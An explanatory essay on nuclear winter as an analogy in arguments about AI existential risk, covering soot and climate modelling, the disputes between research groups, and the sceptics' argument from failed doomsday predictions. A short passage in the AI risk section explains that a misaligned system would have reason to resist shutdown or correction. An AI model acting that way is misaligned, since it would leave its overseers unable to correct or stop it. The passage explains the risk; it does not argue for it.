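# Nuclear winter as an analogy in arguments about AI existential risk

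## Nuclear winter, AI existential risk and the comparison between them

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would darken and cool the Earth and cause famine, even in countries that did not fight. Scientists proposed it in the early 1980s and still disagree about how severe it would be. It is now also cited in arguments about AI existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI risk sceptics cite nuclear winter as a scare that politically motivated scientists oversold. AI risk advocates, who think the danger is serious enough to act on now, can cite it as a sound warning that may have helped to reduce nuclear arsenals. Which side the history supports depends on whether the science held up, how the scientists behaved, whether their warning changed policy, and whether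 AI risk resembles nuclear winter in a relevant way.

### Nuclear winter

In a nuclear winter, nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the fires send black smoke into the stratosphere. No rain falls there to wash the smoke out, so it stays up for years and blocks the sunlight that warms the ground and grows crops. Some researchers reserve the term for cooling so severe that winter temperatures arrive in summer. Others also apply it to milder cooling and to side effects such as reduced rainfall and damage to the ozone layer, as *Public health and nuclear winter* (2023) does.

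Soot, the carbon in the smoke, causes most of the cooling. It absorbs incoming sunlight but lets most of the Earth's outgoing heat escape, which Barbara Goss Levi and Tony Rothman (1985) called an inverse greenhouse effect in *Nuclear Winter*. Sunlight also heats the smoke and the air around it, making the smoke rise further, which researchers call self-lofting. Much of the later dispute concerns the size of the soot injection, the mass of black smoke that reaches the stratosphere, which researchers measure in teragrams (1 Tg is a million tonnes).

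A few studies in the 1960s mentioned that smoke from nuclear fires might affect the climate. Nobody put figures on the effect until 1982, as Levi and Rothman recounted in Physics Today. That year Paul Crutzen of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry and John Birks of the University of Colorado published *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War* in the Swedish journal Ambio. They estimated that smoke from burning cities, forests, farmland and oil and gas fields would cut noon sunlight at the ground by at least half, and possibly by a factor of more than a hundred. They did not calculate how this would change temperatures.

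Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist at a Los Angeles research firm, read the paper and realised that losing so much sunlight could cause severe cold, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985). He worked with Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack of NASA's Ames Research Center and with Carl Sagan, the Cornell astronomer and television presenter. Their study is usually called TTAPS, after the initials of their surnames. They ran several dozen war scenarios through models built to study volcanic eruptions. In April 1983 almost 100 scientists gathered in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to hear the results in detail.

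On 30 October, Sagan (1983) described the findings to the public in *The Nuclear Winter*, an article in the Sunday newspaper supplement Parade, as part of a wider publicity campaign. A two-day conference opened in Washington the next morning. It included a 90-minute television link to Moscow, which *The Long-term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* describes as its climax. In the baseline scenario presented at the conference, as summarised in *After nuclear war*, fires produced 225 million tons of smoke within days, sunlight at the surface fell to a few percent of normal, and temperatures dropped to −23°C.

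The scientific paper, *Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon, Ackerman and colleagues, 1983), came out in Science almost two months later, on 23 December 1983. Its abstract called the results "necessarily imprecise", because nobody could know what kind of war would occur and many physical quantities were uncertain. It still described the most probable effects as serious, and below-freezing temperatures on land as possible. The phrase "nuclear winter" came from Turco, according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* (1984). That same winter, in the policy journal Foreign Affairs, Sagan (1983) concluded in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that the nuclear powers should cut their arsenals below the level that could set off such a catastrophe, to a small percentage of what they then held.

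Other groups had already begun checking the result. TTAPS treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov used a coarse three-dimensional model that included the oceans, and they too found a nuclear winter over land. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023), a sympathetic history that Toon co-wrote, describes this work. Some later inputs suggested a weaker effect. In 1985, Small and Bush estimated that the amount of material that would burn at rural targets was 10 to 100 times smaller than earlier estimates, according to a National Academies review of the field.

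Congress ordered the Defense Department to assess the research. The department replied in 1985 that the possibility of climatic effects only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war and gave no reason to relax deterrence (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024, *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*). In June 1986, the climate modellers Thompson and Schneider reassessed the theory in *Nuclear winter reappraised*. That November, Seitz went further and pronounced the theory dead in a Wall Street Journal article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, which opened with Sagan's own remark that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than others.

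Research on nuclear winter nearly stopped when the Cold War ended. It revived in 2007, when scientists modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan. Scouras and colleagues still regard the science as unresolved. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, also treats the modelling as unsettled, citing both an estimate of more than five billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States and work that predicts far less soot and milder effects. It also concludes that nuclear war would be unlikely to cause human extinction directly. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026), the US National Academies issued their first comprehensive assessment in forty years in 2025, and a United Nations panel should report in 2027.

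### AI existential risk

The worry about AI starts with systems that could outperform people at planning, research, persuasion and computer hacking. If companies build such systems, people's ability to keep them in check will depend on what the systems aim at. Developers shape those aims only indirectly, by adjusting a system in training until its behaviour scores well, so the resulting aims may differ from the ones they intended, a problem researchers call misalignment.

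Loss of control is the situation in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and people cannot stop or correct them. A misaligned system could be dangerous without being hostile. Almost any aim is harder to achieve after a shutdown, so a capable system would have a reason to resist correction. In the strongest version of the argument, from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a sufficiently intelligent system would exterminate humanity unless researchers succeed in aligning its goals on the first try. AI risk advocates differ widely on how likely any of this is. Many people in the field worry more about humans using AI to attack other humans, for instance with engineered diseases, than about systems acting on their own.

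On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement places extinction from AI beside "pandemics and nuclear war" among the dangers the world should prioritise reducing, but does not mention nuclear winter. According to the organisation's press release, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field, and heads of leading AI companies such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

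Public attention to AI existential risk rose sharply in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned, saying that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Several executives endorsed slowing development for safety reasons. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press article of 23 September carried by ABC News, described a heated debate. Coxon conceded that specific scenarios were "very difficult to convey". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissed the arguments as science fiction that helps the companies recruit.

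That article also includes nuclear winter, but as a possible result of AI rather than an analogy for its risks. In one scenario, AI systems trigger a nuclear war that leads to a nuclear winter. (The article attributes the winter to radioactive fallout, which is a separate hazard; the cooling comes from smoke.) The comparison discussed here concerns what people can learn about one warning from the history of another.

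### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy starts from a known case and a disputed one. It points to a feature that the two share, and carries a conclusion over from the first to the second. Written out, it looks like this:

1. The known case has feature F, and conclusion C is true of it.
2. The disputed case also has feature F.
3. So C is probably true of the disputed case.

The argument holds only if F is relevant to C. Suppose a doctor knows that one tablet brings down a fever and has to guess whether a second tablet will do the same. The guess is good if both contain paracetamol, because paracetamol lowers the fever. If the tablets are merely both round and white, the guess is worthless, and finding that they also come in the same size of box does not improve it. Similarly, a difference can spoil a good analogy only if it is relevant, as it would be if the second tablet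 contained a tenth of the dose but not if it merely came from another manufacturer.

Nuclear winter and AI existential risk share many features, including warnings from scientists and the prospect of deaths on an enormous scale. Anyone arguing from one to the other still has to say which shared feature supports the conclusion. For example, the scale of a predicted disaster may be a good reason to investigate it, but it is not evidence that the prediction is true.

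The comparison is also awkward because nuclear winter is itself disputed, and the known case in an analogy should be better understood than the case it is used to explain. TTAPS made a conditional prediction about what would follow a nuclear war, and that prediction remains untested as long as no such war occurs. Sagan acknowledged this in 1983, when he wrote that the long-term consequences of nuclear war were not open to experiment, "at least not more than once". Two people may therefore agree on every fact about AI and still reject each other's analogy because they interpret the nuclear history differently.

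### What people use the comparison for

Few writers compare nuclear winter with AI. More have made arguments about nuclear winter alone that others can apply to AI. Together, these writers use nuclear winter in four main ways.

Some critics cite nuclear winter as a false alarm, one of several predicted catastrophes that never came. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) lists it with radioactive fallout, overpopulation and global warming, and adds AI as the latest entry. He argues that intellectuals keep presenting disasters that are possible in principle as imminent, and that people should wait for a complete argument before they believe the next such warning. Seitz had already dismissed nuclear winter alongside the "Population Bomb" in 1986.

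Landau-Taylor argues that the nuclear winter modellers presented advocacy as science, calling them "activist-scientists" who wanted to terrify world leaders. He sees a similar misuse of numbers in AI forecasting, where he thinks elaborate models make speculative assumptions look rigorous. *The Discovery of Global Warming*, a history of climate science, confirms that the nuclear winter scientists announced their results with the explicit aim of promoting arms control.

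Other writers remember nuclear winter as a warning that worked. Robock and colleagues credit it with helping to end the arms race of the 1980s and with discouraging the use of nuclear weapons since. Part of their case is self-deterrence, in which a country holds back because it expects its own attack to harm it even if no opponent retaliates. Conn (2016), in *X-risk News of the Week*, similarly listed fear of nuclear winter among the reasons for arms reductions. The piece appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on both AI and nuclear risk. Applied to AI, these claims about nuclear weapons would suggest that a credible scientific account of a catastrophe can lead governments to act before it happens.

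The last use treats nuclear winter as a model of cascading harm, in which damage spreads from one system to the next. In *Today's AI Threat*, the security researchers Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack (2024) object to comparing AI to the sudden destruction of a nuclear strike. They prefer the comparison to nuclear winter because its effects would spread through global systems in complex and uncertain ways, as they think disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media already do. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) develops a related model, in which AI causes several separate harms that worsen one another until they add up to a catastrophe.

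### The commoner comparison with the atomic bomb

Nuclear analogies for AI usually compare it to the bomb and focus on how to control a dangerous technology. António Guterres, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, conclude that the differences between the two technologies outweigh the similarities. Both need scarce physical inputs, which are enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb and advanced chips for a leading AI model. But a nuclear programme has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military work, and AI has none, since the same system might help one person to design a drug and another to make a nerve agent. A released model is also far easier to copy than a warhead is to move. AI developers are mostly private companies, which produced 51 notable models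 in 2023, while governments produced two.

Nuclear winter remains a prediction that scientists derived from models of fire, smoke and climate, about an event that nobody has seen. Governments had to decide how much of it to believe before they could decide what to do. With the atomic bomb, nobody doubted after August 1945 what it could do to a city, and the argument moved on to who should have it and under what rules.

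## How the nuclear winter estimate is made and how well it has held up

A forecast of nuclear winter is a chain of estimates. Researchers first assume a war with a certain number of warheads, their explosive power and their targets. They then estimate the area that would burn, the fuel in it, the share of the fuel that would turn into soot and the share of the soot that rain would not wash out. They use a climate model to calculate how far sunlight would lift the smoke and how much the ground would cool. From the cooling, they estimate lost harvests with crop models, and from the lost calories, they estimate deaths. Some of these estimates are far more reliable than others, but people who call nuclear winter debunked and people who say it held up both judge the forecast as a whole.

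### Calculating the soot

The first half of the chain comes down to multiplying five numbers:

*soot left in the air = number of fires × area of each fire × fuel per square metre × share of fuel turned to soot × share of soot surviving rain*

Suppose a war starts 100 fires of 13 square kilometres each, in cities that hold 200 kg of fuel per square metre. The fires cover 1,300 square kilometres and burn 260 Tg of fuel. If 2% of the fuel turns to soot, they produce 5.2 Tg of soot, and if 80% of that is not removed by rain, about 4 Tg stays in the air. Halving any three of the five numbers divides the result by eight, to about 0.5 Tg. A researcher could defend each halving separately, so two careful teams can reach very different estimates without either making an obvious mistake.

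The example's inputs are close to those in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (Toon, Turco and colleagues, 2007), one of the papers that revived the subject. Toon and Turco, both members of the TTAPS team, asked what would happen if two countries each exploded 50 bombs over the other's most crowded districts. Each bomb had a yield of 15 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb.

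| Factor | Example | Toon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fires | 100 | 100, from 50 explosions in each country |
| Area of each fire | 13 km² | 13 km², the area that burned at Hiroshima |
| Fuel per square metre | 200 kg | 120 kg for the United States, 280 kg for Pakistan, 350 kg for India |
| Share turned to soot | 2% | About 2%; their ranges for separate materials imply 0.8% to 3.5% |
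| Share surviving rain | 80% | 80%, which they call an upper limit |

The amount of smoke depends heavily on the choice of targets. A large bomb burns suburbs and open land as well as the city centre, so much of the ground it sets alight holds little fuel. Toon and colleagues calculated that small bombs aimed at city centres make about 100 times as much smoke per kiloton as large ones. They estimated that 50 such small bombs would produce 1.2 Tg of soot in the United States. In 1989 Small had estimated that an attack with 4,000 times as much explosive power would produce 37 Tg of smoke.

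The estimate of burned area assumes that every explosion starts a fire like Hiroshima's. There the flames took about half an hour to spread, and a firestorm, a mass fire that draws in strong winds from all sides, burned from about 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. At Nagasaki, hills shielded parts of the city from the blast and heat. No firestorm formed there, according to *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Modern warheads are often at least ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which may make firestorms more likely, but the two bombings in 1945 are not enough to show this.

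Nobody has measured the fuel in the centres of the world's largest cities, so Toon and colleagues estimated it from population. They divided all the burnable material in the developed world in 1980 by the population, which gave 11 tonnes per person, and multiplied that by the number of people in each target area. Hamburg, which burned in 1943, provides a rough check. The burned districts had about 20,000 people per square kilometre, so the method gives 220 kg of fuel per square metre. Published estimates for the city range from 120 to 470 kg per square metre.

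The method is less reliable for India and Pakistan. Toon and colleagues estimated that city dwellers in poorer countries might have only a third to a half as much burnable material each, but they left that correction out of their totals. Their figures for the two countries add up to about 6.6 Tg of soot, which the correction would reduce to between 2.2 and 3.3 Tg. The estimates could also be too low. One older study put the fuel in the densest American city centres at 630 kg per square metre, five times the average that Toon and colleagues used for American targets.

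Wood made up 83% of the fuel in the inventory, and between 0.2% and 2% of the wood that burns becomes soot. Plastics, petroleum products and asphalt roofing yield several times more soot per kilogram, so the amount of soot from a burning city depends on its mix of materials as well as their total weight.

The last factor is rain. A large fire creates its own cloud, which can wash soot straight back out of the air as "black rain". Toon and colleagues assumed that 80% of the soot survives this. They took the figure from earlier work and supported it with observations of forest fires, where smoke puts so many particles into the cloud that little rain forms. They called this figure an upper limit, along with their assumption that all the fuel burns. They still thought the size and type of the war were more uncertain than anything about the smoke.

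### From soot to cooling and famine

Soot that stays in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, comes down within days or weeks. Toon and colleagues expected a Hiroshima-sized fire to push its smoke into the upper troposphere and usually no higher. Self-lofting would then have to carry the smoke into the stratosphere before rain removed it.

In the TTAPS baseline, a war of 5,000 megatons lowered inland temperatures by about 35°C. The team also calculated that 100 megatons exploded over cities could bring freezing weather in summer. Their model was a single column of air, with no nearby ocean to supply heat and no winds to spread the smoke unevenly.

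Thompson and Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model that included the oceans and winds the earlier model had left out. It also simulated rain removing smoke over time. Their 1986 results showed land in the northern mid-latitudes cooling by roughly 10 to 15°C on average after a war in July, which would feel more like autumn than winter. They judged the most apocalyptic global outcomes extremely improbable but still saw a danger, since a few cold weeks in the growing season can ruin a crop.

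The models of the 1980s made the effect look too brief because they simulated short periods and most did not reach high enough to follow smoke into the upper stratosphere. Climate modellers at Rutgers later used a model that ran for longer and reached higher. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) simulated a regional war that put 5 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere. Sunlight heated the soot, which rose deep into the stratosphere, and the global average temperature fell by about 1.25°C, with some cooling still present a decade later. For a war between the United States and Russia, the group used 150 Tg, which lowered the global average by 7 to 8°C. This drop is smaller than the one in TTAPS, but it is averaged over the oceans as well as the land, and the cooling lasts for years. Parts of North America and Eurasia cooled by more than 20°C.

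The 150 Tg figure itself has to be estimated. *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008) estimated 180 Tg for a war with 4,400 explosions, based on the number of warheads a treaty then allowed the two countries. It also estimated that the war would directly cause 770 million casualties.

In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues, many of them from the same Rutgers and Colorado groups, extended the estimate to food supplies. They modeled the climate after six soot injections, from 5 to 150 Tg, and used the results to simulate four staple crops and the world's fish catch. With 5 Tg, the calories available from crops and fish fell by about 7% over the first five years. With 150 Tg, they fell by about 90% in the worst years. The team then estimated how many people would be without food at the end of the second year if international food trade stopped. The total was about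 255 million with 5 Tg and more than 5 billion with 150 Tg. It was about 2.5 billion with 47 Tg, the amount produced by a simulated war between India and Pakistan with larger weapons.

These figures assume that the war produces the stated amount of soot, that the soot stays in the atmosphere, and that countries stop trading food. Governments could save many people by rationing early, slaughtering livestock and planting hardier crops. The model also leaves out the breakdown of fuel supplies, fertiliser production and public order, so deaths would exceed its estimate in a country whose government collapsed.

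### Disagreement over how high the smoke rises

Most of this work assumed that the smoke was already high in the air. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear warheads, tried to calculate how high it would rise. They took the same war of 100 small bombs and used one model for the fireball, another for the spreading fire and a third for the climate. The simulated fires produced between 3 and 4 Tg of soot, not far from the Rutgers and Colorado figure, but only about 0.2 Tg rose above 12 km. Rain removed most of the rest, and the team concluded that a war of this kind was highly unlikely to cause significant global cooling.

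The two groups roughly agreed on how much soot the war would produce, but their estimates of how much would rise high enough to affect the climate differed by a factor of about 25.

Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that Reisner's team had simulated the wrong kind of fire. The team had based the fuel on a lightly built part of Atlanta and followed the flames for about 40 minutes, and no firestorm formed. At Hiroshima the firestorm began nearly three hours after the explosion. Reisner's team then ran the simulation with far more fuel, up to about 730 kg per square metre, which is twice the highest figure in the table above. Only about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere, but there was so much more soot that this came to about 1.5 Tg. The team's reply therefore defended its method but somewhat weakened its original conclusion.

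Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, the other American laboratory that designs warheads, published a third simulation in 2020. They assumed 5 Tg of soot and varied the density of the fuel and the conditions of the fire. When fuel was sparse, the smoke stayed low and had a small, brief effect on the climate. Fuel dense enough for firestorms sent smoke into the upper troposphere and the stratosphere, and the planet cooled for about four years, at most about half as long as the Rutgers and Colorado models predicted. Their plume model left out the removal of soot by rain inside the fire's own cloud, so they could not test the 80% survival rate.

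Livermore's results suggest that Los Alamos and Rutgers may each be right about a different kind of city. A bomb would send little smoke into the stratosphere from a spread-out suburb but could send a lot from a packed district of old buildings and fuel depots. The disagreement then depends on which places would be hit and how much fuel they contain, and nobody has surveyed either well. The effect of larger warheads also remains an open question, since all three simulations used 15-kiloton bombs. According to the plume studies that Toon and colleagues reviewed in 2007, fires more than about 10 km across can drive smoke deep into the stratosphere by their own heat. A Hiroshima-sized fire is only about 4 km across.

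### The Kuwait oil fires and the 2017 wildfires

No experiment can test the effects of burning 100 cities, but large fires sometimes provide a partial test. In January 1991, before the Gulf War reached Kuwait's oilfields, Sagan warned that smoke from burning wells might rise high enough to disrupt harvests across South Asia. Retreating Iraqi forces then set more than 600 wells on fire. The sky beneath the smoke went black at noon, and the Gulf region cooled by several degrees. But the smoke stayed low and did not disrupt Asia's harvests, and Sagan later admitted his mistake.

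The low intensity of the fires explains much of the result. Toon and colleagues cite an estimate that each well burned at about 300 megawatts. The wells stood about a kilometre apart, so the fires released around 300 watts per square metre of ground. They put the Hiroshima firestorm at 170,000 watts per square metre, more than 500 times as intense, and a fire that intense heats a much stronger column of rising air. This is a good reason to think that Kuwait was a poor test of nuclear winter. It doesn't excuse Sagan's forecast, because he could have made the same comparison in January 1991. Sagan, one of the theory's best-known authors, had misjudged the height of the smoke, which is the step in the theory that critics now attack most.

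The second test went better for the theory. On 11 and 12 August 2017, wildfires in British Columbia sent smoke into the stratosphere. The smoke circled the globe, and satellites could still detect some of it eight months later, according to Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher*. In a 2019 paper in Science, Pengfei Yu and colleagues, including Toon and Robock, compared the smoke with a climate model. It had risen from 12 km to 23 km within two months through self-lofting, at a rate that matched the model if soot made up 2% of the smoke's mass.

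It is harder to judge how long such smoke lasts. The 2017 smoke disappeared about 40% faster than a standard model predicted. Yu and colleagues attributed the gap to chemistry: most of the smoke was organic material, which reacts with ozone and breaks down, while pure soot hardly reacts. If so, smoke from a burning city would last longer because it contains more soot. A sceptic could object that the model failed its first test on persistence and that the researchers adjusted it afterwards to fit. The test was also small. The fires put roughly 0.3 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, of which 2%, or about 0.006 Tg, was soot. That is hundreds of times less soot than the smallest war in the famine study produces.

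The burned cities of the Second World War don't settle the question either. Toon and colleagues estimated that the mass fires in Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki together could have put about 5% as much smoke into the stratosphere as the 100-bomb war they modeled. No instrument of the 1940s could have detected a layer that thin.

### The National Academies review and newer work

The most thorough outside review is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested. The committee reviewed the research on every step of the estimate but did no modelling of its own, so it offers no figure for the soot or the cooling. It described the ability to simulate the climate system as "relatively robust", but found that much less is known about which weapons countries would use and against what targets, how fires would behave, and how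 ecosystems and societies would respond.

The National Academies committee named fire and emissions as one of the two areas of greatest uncertainty. Researchers know less about the fuel in cities than about the fuel in forests. They also have a poor understanding of how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, and of whether a blast wave puts out more fires than it starts. The removal of soot by rain is "a major unknown", and most models of rising smoke leave out the moisture and cloud physics needed to calculate it. Old city fires may be a poor guide, because builders now use different materials and follow stricter fire codes. The second area covers the last steps of the estimate, the effects on ecosystems, food and the economy, where human decisions shape the outcome. Errors also accumulate from one step to the next, so the committee concluded that nobody can put precise numbers on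 the environmental and social results of a given war.

Some of its findings cast doubt on the older studies in particular. Many had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now hold, and some had assumed that a country would fire everything it had. The committee thought a country would more likely fire about half. It proposed four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The largest has fewer than half as many explosions as the war assumed in the 180 Tg estimate.

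Its main recommendation was to organise comparisons in which several teams run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists have done for decades with global warming. Toon complained in October 2026 that no federal agency had set up a research programme in response. He also noted, in the abstract for a lecture at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that there are no measurements of smoke from burning buildings. The soot share in the calculation above is therefore extrapolated from other evidence. Researchers could measure it in peacetime by sampling smoke from building fires.

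The United Nations panel due to report in 2027 will give the organisation's first assessment of the effects of nuclear war since 1988. The General Assembly set it up in December 2024, according to the UN disarmament office's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, the United States abstained and China voted in favour, according to *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists 21 members, including Georgiy Stenchikov, who modelled nuclear winter in Moscow in 1983 and later worked with the Rutgers group, and Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos. The panel consulted governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026 and met in Geneva in September. It was still working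 in November, when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) mentioned it among the efforts to update the science.

Researchers have kept adding climate simulations. Jim Haywood and Ananth Ranjithkumar of the University of Exeter found that a regional war at the Ukraine-Russia border could disrupt the global climate for years (*Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, University of Exeter, 2026). In *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026) found that a small war in the tropics could destroy more of the ozone layer than a large one further north. They released the smoke at an altitude of roughly 9 to 14 km, much as Toon and colleagues had done in 2007. A simulation that starts with smoke at that height can refine estimates of its effects, but it cannot show whether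 the smoke would rise that far.

The ozone results also show how much forecasts can differ for the same amount of soot. Earlier simulations had 5 Tg of soot destroying 20 to 25% of the world's ozone. Later simulations put the loss from the same 5 Tg at about 40%, according to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026). A separate 2021 study found a peak loss of about 75% for 150 Tg. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light, so people and crops would face stronger radiation as the smoke thinned.

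Most studies have tested injections of either 5 Tg or 150 Tg, and few have covered the range between. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (2025) used a Canadian climate model to test injections of 12 to 24 Tg and found that the land warmed. This result from a single model does not overturn those from other models, several of which show the land cooling at 5 Tg. It does support the committee's case for running different models on the same inputs, even for the link that the committee trusted most.

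### What "debunked" and "held up" get right

The original TTAPS numbers and Sagan's forecast about Kuwait can fairly be called debunked, but the theory as a whole cannot. Better models replaced the TTAPS estimate of 35°C of cooling within three years, and the arsenals on which its 5,000-megaton war was based have since shrunk by well over half. For the small war of 100 bombs, the Los Alamos work gives a serious reason to doubt any noticeable cooling. However, Thompson and Schneider still found an effect, though a milder one, and Livermore's team found several years of cooling when the fuel was dense. No study has shown that a large war fought with modern warheads against cities would not affect the climate.

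The mechanism has held up. Models from rival groups agree that several teragrams of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth for years, apart from the one anomaly over land, and the smoke of 2017 rose as predicted. The same cannot be said of the estimates of 150 Tg of soot or 5 billion deaths, because they depend on fires that nobody has measured and on choices that governments have not yet made. Even for the same war of 100 small bombs, published estimates of the soot reaching the stratosphere range from 0.2 Tg to about 5 Tg.

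## The sceptics' argument from doomsday predictions that did not come true

Some AI risk sceptics use nuclear winter in an argument that does not depend on climate science. They say that people have wrongly predicted the end of civilisation many times, so the latest prediction is probably wrong too. Ben Landau-Taylor made the strongest recent version of this argument in Palladium in April 2026. Most writers who argue this way only list failed predictions, but he also explains why false ones would keep appearing.

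### Landau-Taylor's lifecycle of an apocalypse

Landau-Taylor traces the habit of predicting doomsday to the years after the First World War. Victorian intellectuals had worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public took little notice. After 1918, nearly every commentator feared that the next war would end civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that it would, and that air power would do most of the damage.

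Since 1945 the feared cause of doomsday has kept changing. People first feared nuclear explosions, then radioactive fallout and, in the 1980s, nuclear winter. Meanwhile, the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast mass starvation in *The Population Bomb* (1968), and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned of exhausted resources and industrial poisoning. Fear of extreme global warming followed in the late 1980s, and fear of AI after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

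In Landau-Taylor's account, these predictions spread in much the same way. Intellectuals start by describing a danger that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. This part is usually sound, because enough warming would kill everyone, as would enough radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they still acknowledge. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the scenario without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years with no apocalypse, most people lose interest, and nobody announces that it is no longer expected. He finds that AI forecasters still state their caveats, and that popular fear of AI has only recently begun to spread.

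He also concedes that the predictions each have their own reasoning and that people should judge them "on their technical merits", because technology's power to destroy does grow over time. If so, the pattern cannot show that the AI prediction is false, and can only weaken the evidence from the number and standing of the people who believe it. If the public has an appetite for doomsday stories, some people will believe such a prediction whether or not it is true.

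The stages are also a poor way to tell a false alarm from a real one. In *A history of failed predictions of doom*, the journalist Matt Ridley (2012) recounts how fear of ozone loss produced reports of blind rabbits, blind salmon and sheep with cataracts. The sheep had an eye infection, but the ozone layer really had thinned, and governments agreed to stop using the chemicals they blamed. Someone watching at the time would have seen sound science, then a vivid picture, then lost caveats, just as with overpopulation. The loss of interest comes only later, and it also happens when a problem has been solved.

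### How other sceptics treat the nuclear danger

Few other sceptics put nuclear winter and AI on the same list. One example is the Economic Times' *Why I am an Opt’AI’mist* (2025), which answers warnings of extinction from AI by citing resource scarcity and nuclear winter as predicted disasters that never happened. In 2012, Ridley included "nuclear winters" among 16 scares of the previous half century, along with killer bees and mad cow disease, but he did not include AI.

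More often, sceptics list nuclear war itself. The Irish Times' *AI is the latest obsession of the doomsday merchants* (2023) mockingly lists nuclear annihilation, the ozone layer, climate change and then AI. *DONT PAUSE AI RESEARCH*, an article in Reason magazine, cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds against humanity surviving the century at about three to one. Russell is a doubtful example of a failed prophet, because he gave survival about one chance in four, and events with that probability happen often. His forecast looks worse than one that gave survival a 99% chance, but a single outcome cannot show which was right.

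Two prominent sceptics agree with Landau-Taylor about AI but reject part of his list, because they consider the nuclear danger real. The psychologist Steven Pinker compares extinction by AI to the Y2K bug, a date fault that experts expected to cripple computers on 1 January 2000 but that did very little. Yet he calls nuclear war a real threat that is "nowhere near being solved". *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James Lewis of the Washington think tank CSIS, dismisses AI as the latest in a series of panics but treats nuclear weapons as the only technology that has ever posed an existential threat. Lewis thinks the real danger of nuclear war taught people to imagine the false ones.

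### Which predictions reality has tested

An unfulfilled prediction counts against the people who made it only if it had a chance to come true. Landau-Taylor's cases differ a good deal in this respect.

| Prediction | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The next great war will destroy European civilisation | The war killed about 7% of Europeans, and the continent recovered | Tested and failed |
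| Overpopulation will cause mass famine in the 1970s | Death rates fell and food per person rose | Tested and failed |
| Key metals will run out by about 1990 | Metals became cheaper | Tested and failed |
| Pollution will make the world uninhabitable | Wealthy countries required industry to clean up | Partly averted by action |
| Extreme warming will make the world uninhabitable | Some dated forecasts failed, clean energy spread, and warming continues | Partly averted, partly still open |
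| Cobalt bombs will irradiate the whole Earth | Nobody built one | Never triggered |
| Nuclear war will cause a nuclear winter | No nuclear war followed | Never triggered |

The famine forecast is the clearest failure. Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked on now", so he had already ruled out a rescue. Forecasts of resource depletion also failed. In 1970 Harrison Brown, a member of the National Academy of Sciences, forecast that lead, zinc, tin, gold and silver would all be gone by 1990. Pinker explains that such forecasts fail because a material's price rises as it becomes scarce, which encourages people to use less of it, dig deeper or find a substitute.

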